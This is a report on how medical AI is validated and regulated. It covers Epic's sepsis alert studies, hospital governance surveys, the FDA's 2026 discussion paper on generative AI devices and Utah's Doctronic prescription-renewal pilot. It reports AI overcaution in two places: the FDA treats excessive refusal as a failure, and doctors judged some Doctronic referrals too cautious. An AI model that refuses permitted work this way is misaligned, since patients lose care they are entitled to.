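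Epic also denied that the model was secret. Customers' administrators could see the full formula, and Epic posted accuracy figures on a website for customers. This was a private evaluation in the sense used earlier, because a hospital could read Epic's results before switching on the alert, but patients and outside researchers could not. The Michigan team complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents."

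The dispute over what counts as sepsis is harder to settle. No single test proves that a patient has it, so researchers have to infer it from the record. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called billing codes alone an imprecise definition. The choice of definition can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues cite another hospital that validated the first version using diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

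The timing of predictions matters because the model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score may rise because of the doctor's judgment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as possibly "cribbing doctors' suspicions." In 2024, another Michigan team tested this by using only predictions made before treatment began. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

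Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found broadly similar results in two county emergency departments: a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single formula with many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

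Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first tuned it on local data. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
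| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and it remained useful when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Most alerts were still false, even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC but the lowest rate of sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts.

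The last row of the table makes the results look somewhat better than they were. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added little.

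Dutta and colleagues tested the new version against three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal quality reports, 0.89 under the one Epic had trained the model to predict and 0.85 under the government's surveillance definition. At the thresholds that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 6.8%, 11.4% and 5.9% of flagged patients had sepsis under the three definitions, respectively. The federal quality definition had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Epic's because it counted the fewest patients as having sepsis.

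Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. The main evidence that they might is a before-and-after comparison at a hospital where the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after it introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital identified cases from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

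### Testing at each hospital

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients that its own threshold of 14 catches. Each hospital therefore needs to test the alert on its own patients before relying on it, a step known as local validation.

Mass General Brigham tested its model in a shadow deployment, which means running a system on live cases without letting its outputs influence decisions. The hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 of their own past encounters. From March to August 2024 it scored every adult patient, but clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers compared the scores with the outcomes of 198,494 encounters, checked their definitions against a random sample of 35 records and looked for week-by-week changes in accuracy. Before any nurse had to answer an alert, they learned that the balanced threshold would flag 21% of encounters.

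This is much harder to do later. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

Hospitals also have to keep checking the alert after launch, when its effect on care can distort the results. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis. The alert may then count as correct partly because it prompted the orders. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced, and found no significant change.

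Most American hospitals report doing at least some of this work. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyze a national survey in which 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. The table covers only the hospitals that used it.

| | For at least some models | For all or most models |
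|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals checking the accuracy of all or most models was up from 63% a year earlier. But the figures are self-reported, about half of hospitals did not respond, and the percentages don't measure how thorough the checks were. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to evaluate it locally.

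Few of these checks are made public, so one hospital's findings rarely help another. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed outside validations of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025 and included 22 studies covering 34 sites, according to TechTarget.

### What the 2025 guidance asks of hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with thousands of members, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask before buying a tool how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that represents their patients. After launch, they should check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than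 those that help with paperwork. They should also arrange for vendors to tell them about updates, since an update may require an unplanned check.

A hospital following this advice in 2018 would have had a good chance of noticing that the sepsis alert was missing most cases. But the guidance is voluntary, and it sets no minimum accuracy, test length or schedule for checks. A hospital could ask the vendor all the right questions, get poor answers and still switch on the alert. England's health service, by contrast, requires a safety case.

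The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent body, which can share the lessons without naming the hospital. In August 2026 the patient-safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). Such a network is better at collecting mistakes staff notice than ones they don't, because a nurse can report a dangerous recommendation but may never know that an alert failed to go off.

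The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification, which its leaders designed to suit small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The guidance behind the certification covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate the tools themselves, so a certificate is weak evidence that any particular alert works.

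### The assurance laboratories

In late 2023 CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of independent "assurance laboratories" that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. They later spoke of about 30 laboratories, located to reflect the country's geography and population. Biden administration officials supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to do the work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

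Critics objected mainly to who would be in charge. CHAI's backers included Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic, and the venture capital firm a16z argued that these incumbents would control which start-ups reached the market. Four Republican members of Congress warned of "regulatory capture" in a letter described in Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. Laboratories at academic hospitals might also have had to handle companies' trade secrets, and in October 2024 CHAI's members were still discussing who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest.

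CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed in early 2025 because hospitals wanted something else. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Anderson concluded that hospitals most needed help monitoring models after launch, and CHAI began promoting companies that sell that service. One project from May 2025 still resembled the original plan. The company BeeKeeper AI would test different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on patient data from two medical schools, inside a secure system.

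Federal support had ended by October 2025. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused CHAI of acting as a regulator for the benefit of its backers. They refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories or any other regulatory model that the department could not hold accountable.

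The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to a vendor testing its own product, and most hospitals had only the vendor's tests when they adopted the sepsis alert. A laboratory with data from a few unrelated hospitals would probably have found the first version's weaknesses before so many hospitals adopted it. Each hospital would still have needed to validate the alert locally, because the laboratory could not have determined which threshold it should use.

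Small hospitals lose the most from the plan's collapse because they are the least able to run such tests alone. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, but a 25-bed hospital can hardly afford to. Tobey and colleagues report that the Health AI Partnership, led by an institute at Duke University, has piloted a more modest solution, a hub-and-spoke network to help local organizations that lack the resources to evaluate their own AI tools.

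## The FDA's proposed risk grid for generative AI medical devices

The first sepsis alert reached hundreds of hospitals without an FDA review. The agency is now considering what evidence to require for devices built on generative AI, which produces new text or images. It published its ideas on August 18, 2026, in a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

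The FDA published the paper to collect comments on 26 questions. The paper sets no policy and is neither draft nor final guidance, so companies cannot treat it as a list of the evidence they must submit. The FDA has left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper describes. In its press release, the agency linked the effort to the Trump administration's aim of bringing medical products to market faster.

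### Three classes of device

American law already sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, most of which companies can sell without FDA review first. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as blood pressure monitors. A company usually gets clearance for a Class II device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate, and often doesn't need a new clinical trial to show this. Class III covers high-risk products such as implanted pacemakers, and a company generally needs clinical data to prove that they are safe and effective. A new type of device without a predicate falls into Class III by default, but the company can ask the FDA to place it in a lower class.

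Generative AI fits this system poorly. A new generative product has few predicates, because most of the 1,000 or more AI devices the FDA has authorized are not generative, according to MedTech Dive. A chatbot is also harder to test than software with a single task, such as measuring a tumor on a scan, because people can type anything into it and it may answer the same question differently the next time. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the agency's concern that testing a sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical for such products.

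At least one product based on a language model has obtained clearance through a predicate. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. UpDoc's model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol limits what it can do, and a clinician supervises.

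### Independence and consequences

The discussion paper's central idea is a grid for rating what a product does. One axis has four steps, based on how independently the software acts. The other runs from limited to severe, based on the possible consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The examples below are the FDA's, except the supervised one, which is invented.

| Activity | What the software does | Examples, from milder to graver consequences |
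|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Informs without pointing to a next step | A cardiovascular risk score |
| Action-directing information | Points the user to a particular step | Cream for poison ivy; whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Action under supervision | Acts while a clinician oversees it | A drafted prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Acts alone | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat; clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

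The poison ivy advice ranks low and the advice on chest pain and insulin ranks high, although the software only provides text in all three cases. Wrong advice about a rash usually means more itching, while errors about chest pain or insulin can kill. When the software acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics ranks below starting stroke treatment, because clot-dissolving drugs can be fatal if the stroke turns out to be a bleed.

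*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for managing device risks that combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software acts more independently, fewer people can catch its errors, so an error is more likely to cause harm.

That reasoning assumes that supervisors catch errors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by almost half when the supposed AI was wrong. A product that acts under supervision may be nearly as risky as an autonomous one if the supervisor approves almost everything. A company that claims the lower step for its product should have to show how often supervisors stop a bad action.

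The FDA would judge how directive a product is by the substance of its output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to dosing advice would not lower its rating. Testers would also have to consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts about insulin can end with an instruction to inject more of it. They would count errors of too much caution as well as too little, so a company could not make its chatbot safe by having it send every user to the emergency department.

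Products for patients may rank higher in risk than products for clinicians because patients have less expertise to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes any such presumption. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate medication change.

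The activity axis already captures this contrast, since the second tool is more directive. It is harder to compare two tools that give the same advice, one to a doctor and the other to a patient. The Oxford trial supports ranking the patient's tool as higher risk, because its participants often could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The Chamber's stronger objection is that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on the grid. An app that tells a man he has a 22% chance of a heart attack within ten years is giving a risk score. If it adds that most people with this score take a statin, the classification is less clear, and two companies could describe the same sentence differently. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples from different areas of medicine. It also warns that sharp cut-offs would encourage companies to design around them instead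 of reducing the risk.

### Benchmarking the finished product

The FDA modeled its approach to evidence on the training and licensing of doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medicine relies on exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. Before sale, a device would similarly go through benchmarking, which involves no patients, and then clinical confirmation, which comes closer to real care.

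Companies would have to benchmark "the final user-facing device," including its instructions, filters and connections to other software, rather than only the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. A high HealthBench score for the foundation model would therefore not show that a product built on it is safe.

A hypothetical phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes asks each evening about that morning's blood sugar and tells the user how much long-acting (basal) insulin to inject. The app is action-directing, and the consequences of an error are severe because too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death. A company would choose from the FDA's list of ten benchmarking elements according to the product's intended use and risk. The tests in the table are also hypothetical.

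| Element | A possible test of the insulin app |
|---|---|
| Recognizing and escalating emergencies | The user mentions, several messages in, that she feels shaky and confused |
| Staying within scope | The user asks for a child's dose, then pleads with the app to make an exception |
| Uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | The readings contradict each other, so the app should refer the user to the clinic |
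| Clinical knowledge | The user has just started taking a steroid, which raises blood sugar |
| Gathering information | The app must ask about missed injections before it raises the dose |
| Calculation and measurement | The user types "7" without a unit |
| Communication | The app must state the dose in words that a poor reader can follow |
| Robustness | Testers enter the same facts 50 times in different orders and compare the doses |
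| Performance across groups | Testers write the same case in several dialects and at several levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | The app can set an insulin pump and must get human approval before an irreversible step |

The last test would apply only if the company gave the app control of a pump. The missing unit is a more ordinary hazard. A morning blood sugar of 7 millimoles per liter, the unit used in Britain, is unremarkable. It equals 126 milligrams per deciliter, the American unit, in which a reading of 7 would be a dire emergency. A good app would ask which unit the user meant.

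The FDA counts excessive refusal as a failure too, so the company could not pass by making the app decline every difficult question. The company would also have to set its methods and passing scores before testing. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

The same independence requirement would apply if the judge were another language model. HealthBench would not meet it for a product built on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI both developed the test and supplied the grader. Innolitics favors automated judges because they could reduce how many cases human experts must grade, for example from 10,000 reports to 1,000. But an independent judge could still be wrong, because two companies' models may make the same mistake about insulin if both were trained on the same inaccurate websites. Human experts would therefore still need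 to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

The FDA identifies three problems with publicly available benchmarks: contamination, saturation and a lack of representativeness. Some of the medical exam questions discussed earlier showed signs of contamination and saturation. A benchmark is unrepresentative if its cases differ from those of the people who will use the product. For instance, exam questions about diabetes rarely resemble a message such as "sugar was 7ish, felt weird, might have injected twice."

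Innolitics interprets the paper as open to a common exam that every company would take, so that reviewers could compare scores between products. This would be more useful than having each company write its own test, but companies would be tempted to train their models on it. It would be sensible for an independent body to publish the methods and scores but keep the questions secret, somewhat as NIST's testing program does.

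The Chamber objects to the word "competency," which the FDA uses for the whole approach, because it implies a general, humanlike ability. The Chamber would prefer to test particular tasks under defined conditions. The distinction matters for testing. Exams work for doctors partly because human skills tend to go together, so someone who can explain what a steroid does to blood sugar can almost certainly tell 7 from 70. Language models' skills are less predictable. In the asthma experiment described earlier, one model recommended emergency care in every run or in none, depending on the answer format. A company therefore can't assume that its app will do well on a task just because it did well on a related one.

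### Confirming the results with patients and clinicians

Benchmarking may miss problems that arise in real use, so the FDA describes five methods of clinical confirmation. They are listed here in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure, with the insulin app as the example.

| Method | How it could work for the insulin app | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The app suggests doses from past patients' data, and testers compare them with the doses clinicians chose | Nobody knows how the patients would have responded to the app's doses |
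| Shadow deployment | The app receives live readings, but clinicians set the doses without seeing its advice | Patients cannot answer the app's questions |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play people with diabetes and talk to the app | The actors do not have to live with the dose |
| Clinician adjudication | Specialists judge the app's advice on real cases, perhaps without knowing its source | Good advice may still confuse the patient |
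| Prospective study | Patients use the app, and researchers track their blood sugar and emergencies | An undiscovered error could hurt a participant |

Shadow deployment suited the sepsis alert at Mass General Brigham because the software only had to read records. It is less suited to a chatbot, which may need to ask the user questions. If the app needs to ask whether the user skipped dinner, somebody has to relay the question, and then its output is no longer hidden. The company could run the app on a nurse's conversation with the patient, but that would test it on better information than users would give it on their own. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when evidence from shadow deployment would be good enough.

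Actors can fill part of that gap. One could play a man who nearly fainted last night but mentions it only if the app asks. Actors are probably more realistic than the simulated patients that Bean and colleagues tried. But they have learned their parts, so they may not leave things out or misread replies as the Oxford trial's untrained users did. Of the five methods, only a prospective study would directly measure whether patients inject the right dose.

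The FDA suggests it might not require such a study for every device. That is sensible for the poison ivy adviser, where actors and a review of past cases could provide enough evidence. Skipping the study would be hard to justify for the insulin app, unless the company had strong evidence from a very similar product.

Testers also need a standard to compare the app with, and many medical questions have no single right answer. The FDA proposes either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice." The choice matters because about half of clinicians do better than the median one. An app at that level would improve care for a patient who would otherwise adjust her insulin alone, but perhaps not for one who sees a specialist every month.

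The median can also hide rare but dangerous errors. An app might match the typical clinician on 999 nights and recommend ten times the right dose on the next. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is dangerous, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases with no dangerous doses. An automated benchmark can cover that many cases, but having specialists review each one would be expensive. The FDA acknowledges that some confirmation studies may be too small to support traditional measures of effectiveness, and it has asked for advice on sample sizes.

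### What the grid leaves undecided

The most practical objection is that a company could place its product on the grid and still not know what evidence to collect. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA would require more evidence for higher-risk devices but has not specified how much for each region of the grid. The insulin app's maker would know that it faces close scrutiny, but not whether that means 300 test conversations or 3,000, or whether actors could replace a randomized trial.

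Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Nothing in the paper establishes that the upper right corner means Class III. The insulin app's class could determine whether it needs only a comparison with an existing device or a full application with clinical data.

The Chamber supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a company needs, but wants the FDA to keep it separate from device classification. It argues that existing law determines a device's class and route to market. The legal point seems right, since a discussion paper cannot change the classes. This makes the grid's missing link to evidence more important, because companies have little reason to care where their products fall on the grid if it affects neither the class nor the evidence required.

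Lenz raises the more basic problem that the FDA has not discussed how to write design requirements for a product whose answers vary. Device makers normally derive their passing scores from these requirements. Suppose the insulin app's maker requires every dose to be within two units of a specialist's choice. That allows an error of about 3% for someone who takes 60 units, but 25% for someone who takes eight. A product could therefore meet a badly chosen requirement and still be unsafe.

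Lenz also regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, the established steps of checking that a device meets its specification and that it meets users' needs. If so, the FDA could probably fit the two stages into its current process fairly easily. The ten elements would still be a useful checklist of ways a medical chatbot can fail.

The grid covers only medical devices, so it cannot protect patients from risky software that the law does not treat as a device. Covington notes that the FDA has not clarified which generative AI functions count as devices, and the agency itself accepts that some healthcare uses fall outside its oversight. The early sepsis alert probably escaped review in this way.

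### A confidential file on the underlying model

Most companies that make medical chatbots will probably rent a foundation model from a larger developer, and they may know little about how that developer trained it. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer would give the agency information about the model in confidence, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. MedTech Dive compares this to the way a maker of gel capsules for drugs can inform the regulator about its product without giving the recipe to every drug company that uses it.

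The file could cover the model's architecture, the source of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and its results for different groups of patients. It could also include a promise to warn device makers about updates. Submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the maker of the insulin app would still have to prove that the finished app worked.

If the developer disclosed that its training data included a public set of diabetes questions, the FDA could disregard the app's score on those questions. Reviewers could also learn from the developer about a weakness that the app's maker had not found.

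Patients, hospitals and outside researchers would learn none of this from the file. Epic's customers could at least read the company's accuracy figures for its sepsis alert, but here a hospital might know only that a confidential file exists. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of the model's safeguards could help people evade them. There seems to be less reason to withhold from hospitals that a model does worse for patients who speak a particular dialect. The FDA could let developers keep their architecture confidential while requiring device makers to publish failures that affect care.

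Developers might decline to take part anyway. The FDA recognizes that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and has asked what would make the file worthwhile. A large developer earns little from any one medical app and may prefer not to give a regulator a written list of its model's faults. Device makers could push for disclosure by choosing suppliers that provide it, but small start-ups have little bargaining power.

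### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale. If it did, the insulin app might reach patients after benchmarking and a small study, without a large trial. Its maker would rerun the benchmarks periodically, independent clinicians would review a sample of real conversations, and software would monitor for signs of changing performance. The FDA has also asked whether AI agents could do some of the supervision.

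Innolitics, a consultancy that sells the kind of testing involved, makes the strongest case for the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. A study before sale covers one version of the product and one group of people, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before the product earns any money. Monitoring covers the actual users and continues when the model changes.

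Monitoring is most clearly valuable when the underlying model is updated. Suppose the insulin app fails one benchmark case in 1,000, and then the foundation model's developer changes the model without notice. If the app's maker reruns the 1,000 cases that night and finds 20 failures, it can withdraw the app before most users ask for their next dose. A trial completed the year before could not have caught the change. Lenz notes that the current quality rules require new checks when a company changes its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change by its maker.

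Monitoring is a weak substitute for finding a fault before launch. Suppose 10,000 people use the app every night and one dose in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes ten dangerous doses a night. If clinicians review a random 1% of conversations and recognize every dangerous dose they see, they will find one about every ten nights, by which time users will have received about 100.

A limited release would greatly improve those odds. With 200 users, the same app would give a dangerous dose about once every five nights, and clinicians could review every conversation before the user injected anything. The company could then expand the release in stages as it gathered evidence. Utah has tried a supervised approach with prescription renewals.

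The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI* report. The Coalition for Health AI, which once planned the assurance laboratories, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen surveillance afterwards, according to Targeted News Service. That amounts to rejecting the trade of less evidence before sale for more monitoring afterwards.

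Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want manufacturers to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that they are best equipped to evaluate their products. The FDA's paper also assigns monitoring mainly to manufacturers, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. This would spare small hospitals a job many cannot afford. But a manufacturer that finds a fault after launch has to weigh patients' safety against its sales, which is a good reason to have independent clinicians review the conversations.

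Comments on an earlier FDA request about measuring how AI devices perform in practice suggest that both halves of the bargain would face resistance. The American Hospital Association supported the basic idea and suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance while maintaining safety, according to 24x7. But MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring and preferred to rely on existing quality rules. If companies won lighter review before sale and defeated binding monitoring, patients would be worse off than under either system.

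Lenz thinks the FDA, too, may be unable to enforce the monitoring ideas without new legal powers. She notes that existing guidance already lets the agency use data collected after a device goes on sale to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

The trade is easiest to defend for products low on the grid, such as the poison ivy adviser. For products higher up, it should also depend on how quickly errors are detected, which the grid does not measure. A bad insulin dose often shows up on a glucose meter within hours. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to stay at home and he dies, its maker may never find out. Both products direct the user's actions and have severe consequences, but monitoring would protect the chatbot's users far less, so the FDA should demand more evidence before the chatbot is sold.

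### The agency's next step

Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on October 1, 2026, the FDA made draft guidance on generative AI one of its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to finalize its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle. It accepted feedback on its priorities until November 30.

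Meeting that target would be fast for the FDA. According to Covington, the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance took several more years. It began authorizing individual products with pre-approved plans for future changes as early as 2020, so companies could infer its policy from those decisions. Makers of generative AI devices may also have to infer the FDA's policy from individual authorizations.

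## Utah's supervised pilot of prescription renewals by AI

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI that acts on its own, but Utah has already begun testing one such product on patients. In January 2026 the state announced that residents could renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic. Someone whose blood pressure pills are running out can answer the system's questions online instead of waiting for an appointment. A doctor checks every renewal at first, but the AI is eventually meant to approve most of them alone.

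Laws normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah could make an exception because it has a regulatory sandbox. In such a program, a government relaxes a rule for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn whether the rule should change. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, but the agency that enforces the rule must also agree to relax it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic's term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision.

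### Which drugs the AI can renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although it is titled a draft, lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The pilot excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, it also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

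Despite the laboratory exclusion, the list includes some drugs for which laboratory tests matter. The memorandum explains that kidney tests matter for patients on the diabetes drug metformin, which is on the list. It also proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for three blood thinners and a diuretic that were on the list from the start.

To request a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that holds patients' dispensing histories. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

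A dispensing history can be misleading. Suppose a hospital told a man last week to stop taking his blood thinner because of internal bleeding. His old prescription may still look active, and the AI will have no information about the bleeding unless he mentions it. His full medical record would probably show the bleeding.

The office considered requiring access to such records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information, and that a strict rule would shut out many of the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The comparison is only partly convincing, as the office concedes. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

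### Releasing the system in stages

The original agreement divided the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | If the AI makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The doctor can stop it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already be taking the drug |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% | Most mistakes depend on a patient or pharmacist noticing |

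Each phase limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt and produces evidence for the next phase. If doctors in Phase 1 found that the AI often overlooked drug interactions, the state could keep the AI in that phase until Doctronic fixed the problem. Unlike a shadow deployment, the pilot also shows whether patients can follow the questions and whether pharmacies can process the prescriptions.

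This works only if poor results stop the system from advancing. The office says they do, and that pilots like this one usually have to agree with doctors at a set numerical rate. But Doctronic's original agreement lists the rates the company must measure without setting a passing score for any of them. Setting passing scores in advance would make it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

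The state has since made the first step stricter by requiring doctors to review 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can move to Phase 2. The office must still approve the move. The agreement lists nine drug classes, so if the groups match them, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in total.

Reviewing by group keeps successful allergy-pill renewals from counting toward the total for heart drugs. This only partly solves the problem, because drugs within a group also differ. The blood-thinner group includes aspirin as well as rivaroxaban, which can cause severe bleeding. That group could reach 250 renewals with very few of them for rivaroxaban.

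The amount of physician review in Phase 2 needs clarifying before the phase begins. Under the agreement, doctors would review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases. That would make Phase 2 much like Phase 3, and the state would lose most of the evidence it was meant to gather in Phase 2.

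### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose the AI makes a serious error, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone with internal bleeding, once in every 5,000 renewals. The chance that 250 renewals include no such error is 0.9998 to the power of 250, or about 95%, so doctors reviewing them would probably see no sign of the fault. The same calculation works for larger reviews.

| Renewals reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one such error |
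|---|---|
| 250 | 5% |
| 1,250 | 22% |
| 2,250 | 36% |
| 15,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the doctor always recognizes the error. If the AI later handled 100,000 renewals a year, about 20 patients would be affected, and doctors checking 5–10% of cases would expect to see only one or two of them.

The reviews are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. An error that occurs once in 50 renewals would almost certainly appear among 250, so finding none is good evidence that the AI does not routinely fail to ask about pregnancy, for example. To look for rarer dangers, Doctronic could test the system on thousands of fictional patients, many with a hidden reason why the drug should be refused. Such a test could include more cases of internal bleeding than would occur in years of the pilot, without putting anyone at risk.

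### Results from the first five months

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, any complaints, and a random sample of anonymized cases. It must also report any harm to patients it learns of. In May, the state published results for the first five months. The following figures, per 1,000 requests, are calculated from percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare.

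| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information given | 22 |
| **AI passed the request to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

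The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The higher figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed a sample of the 655 accepted renewals, they might have questioned some of them.

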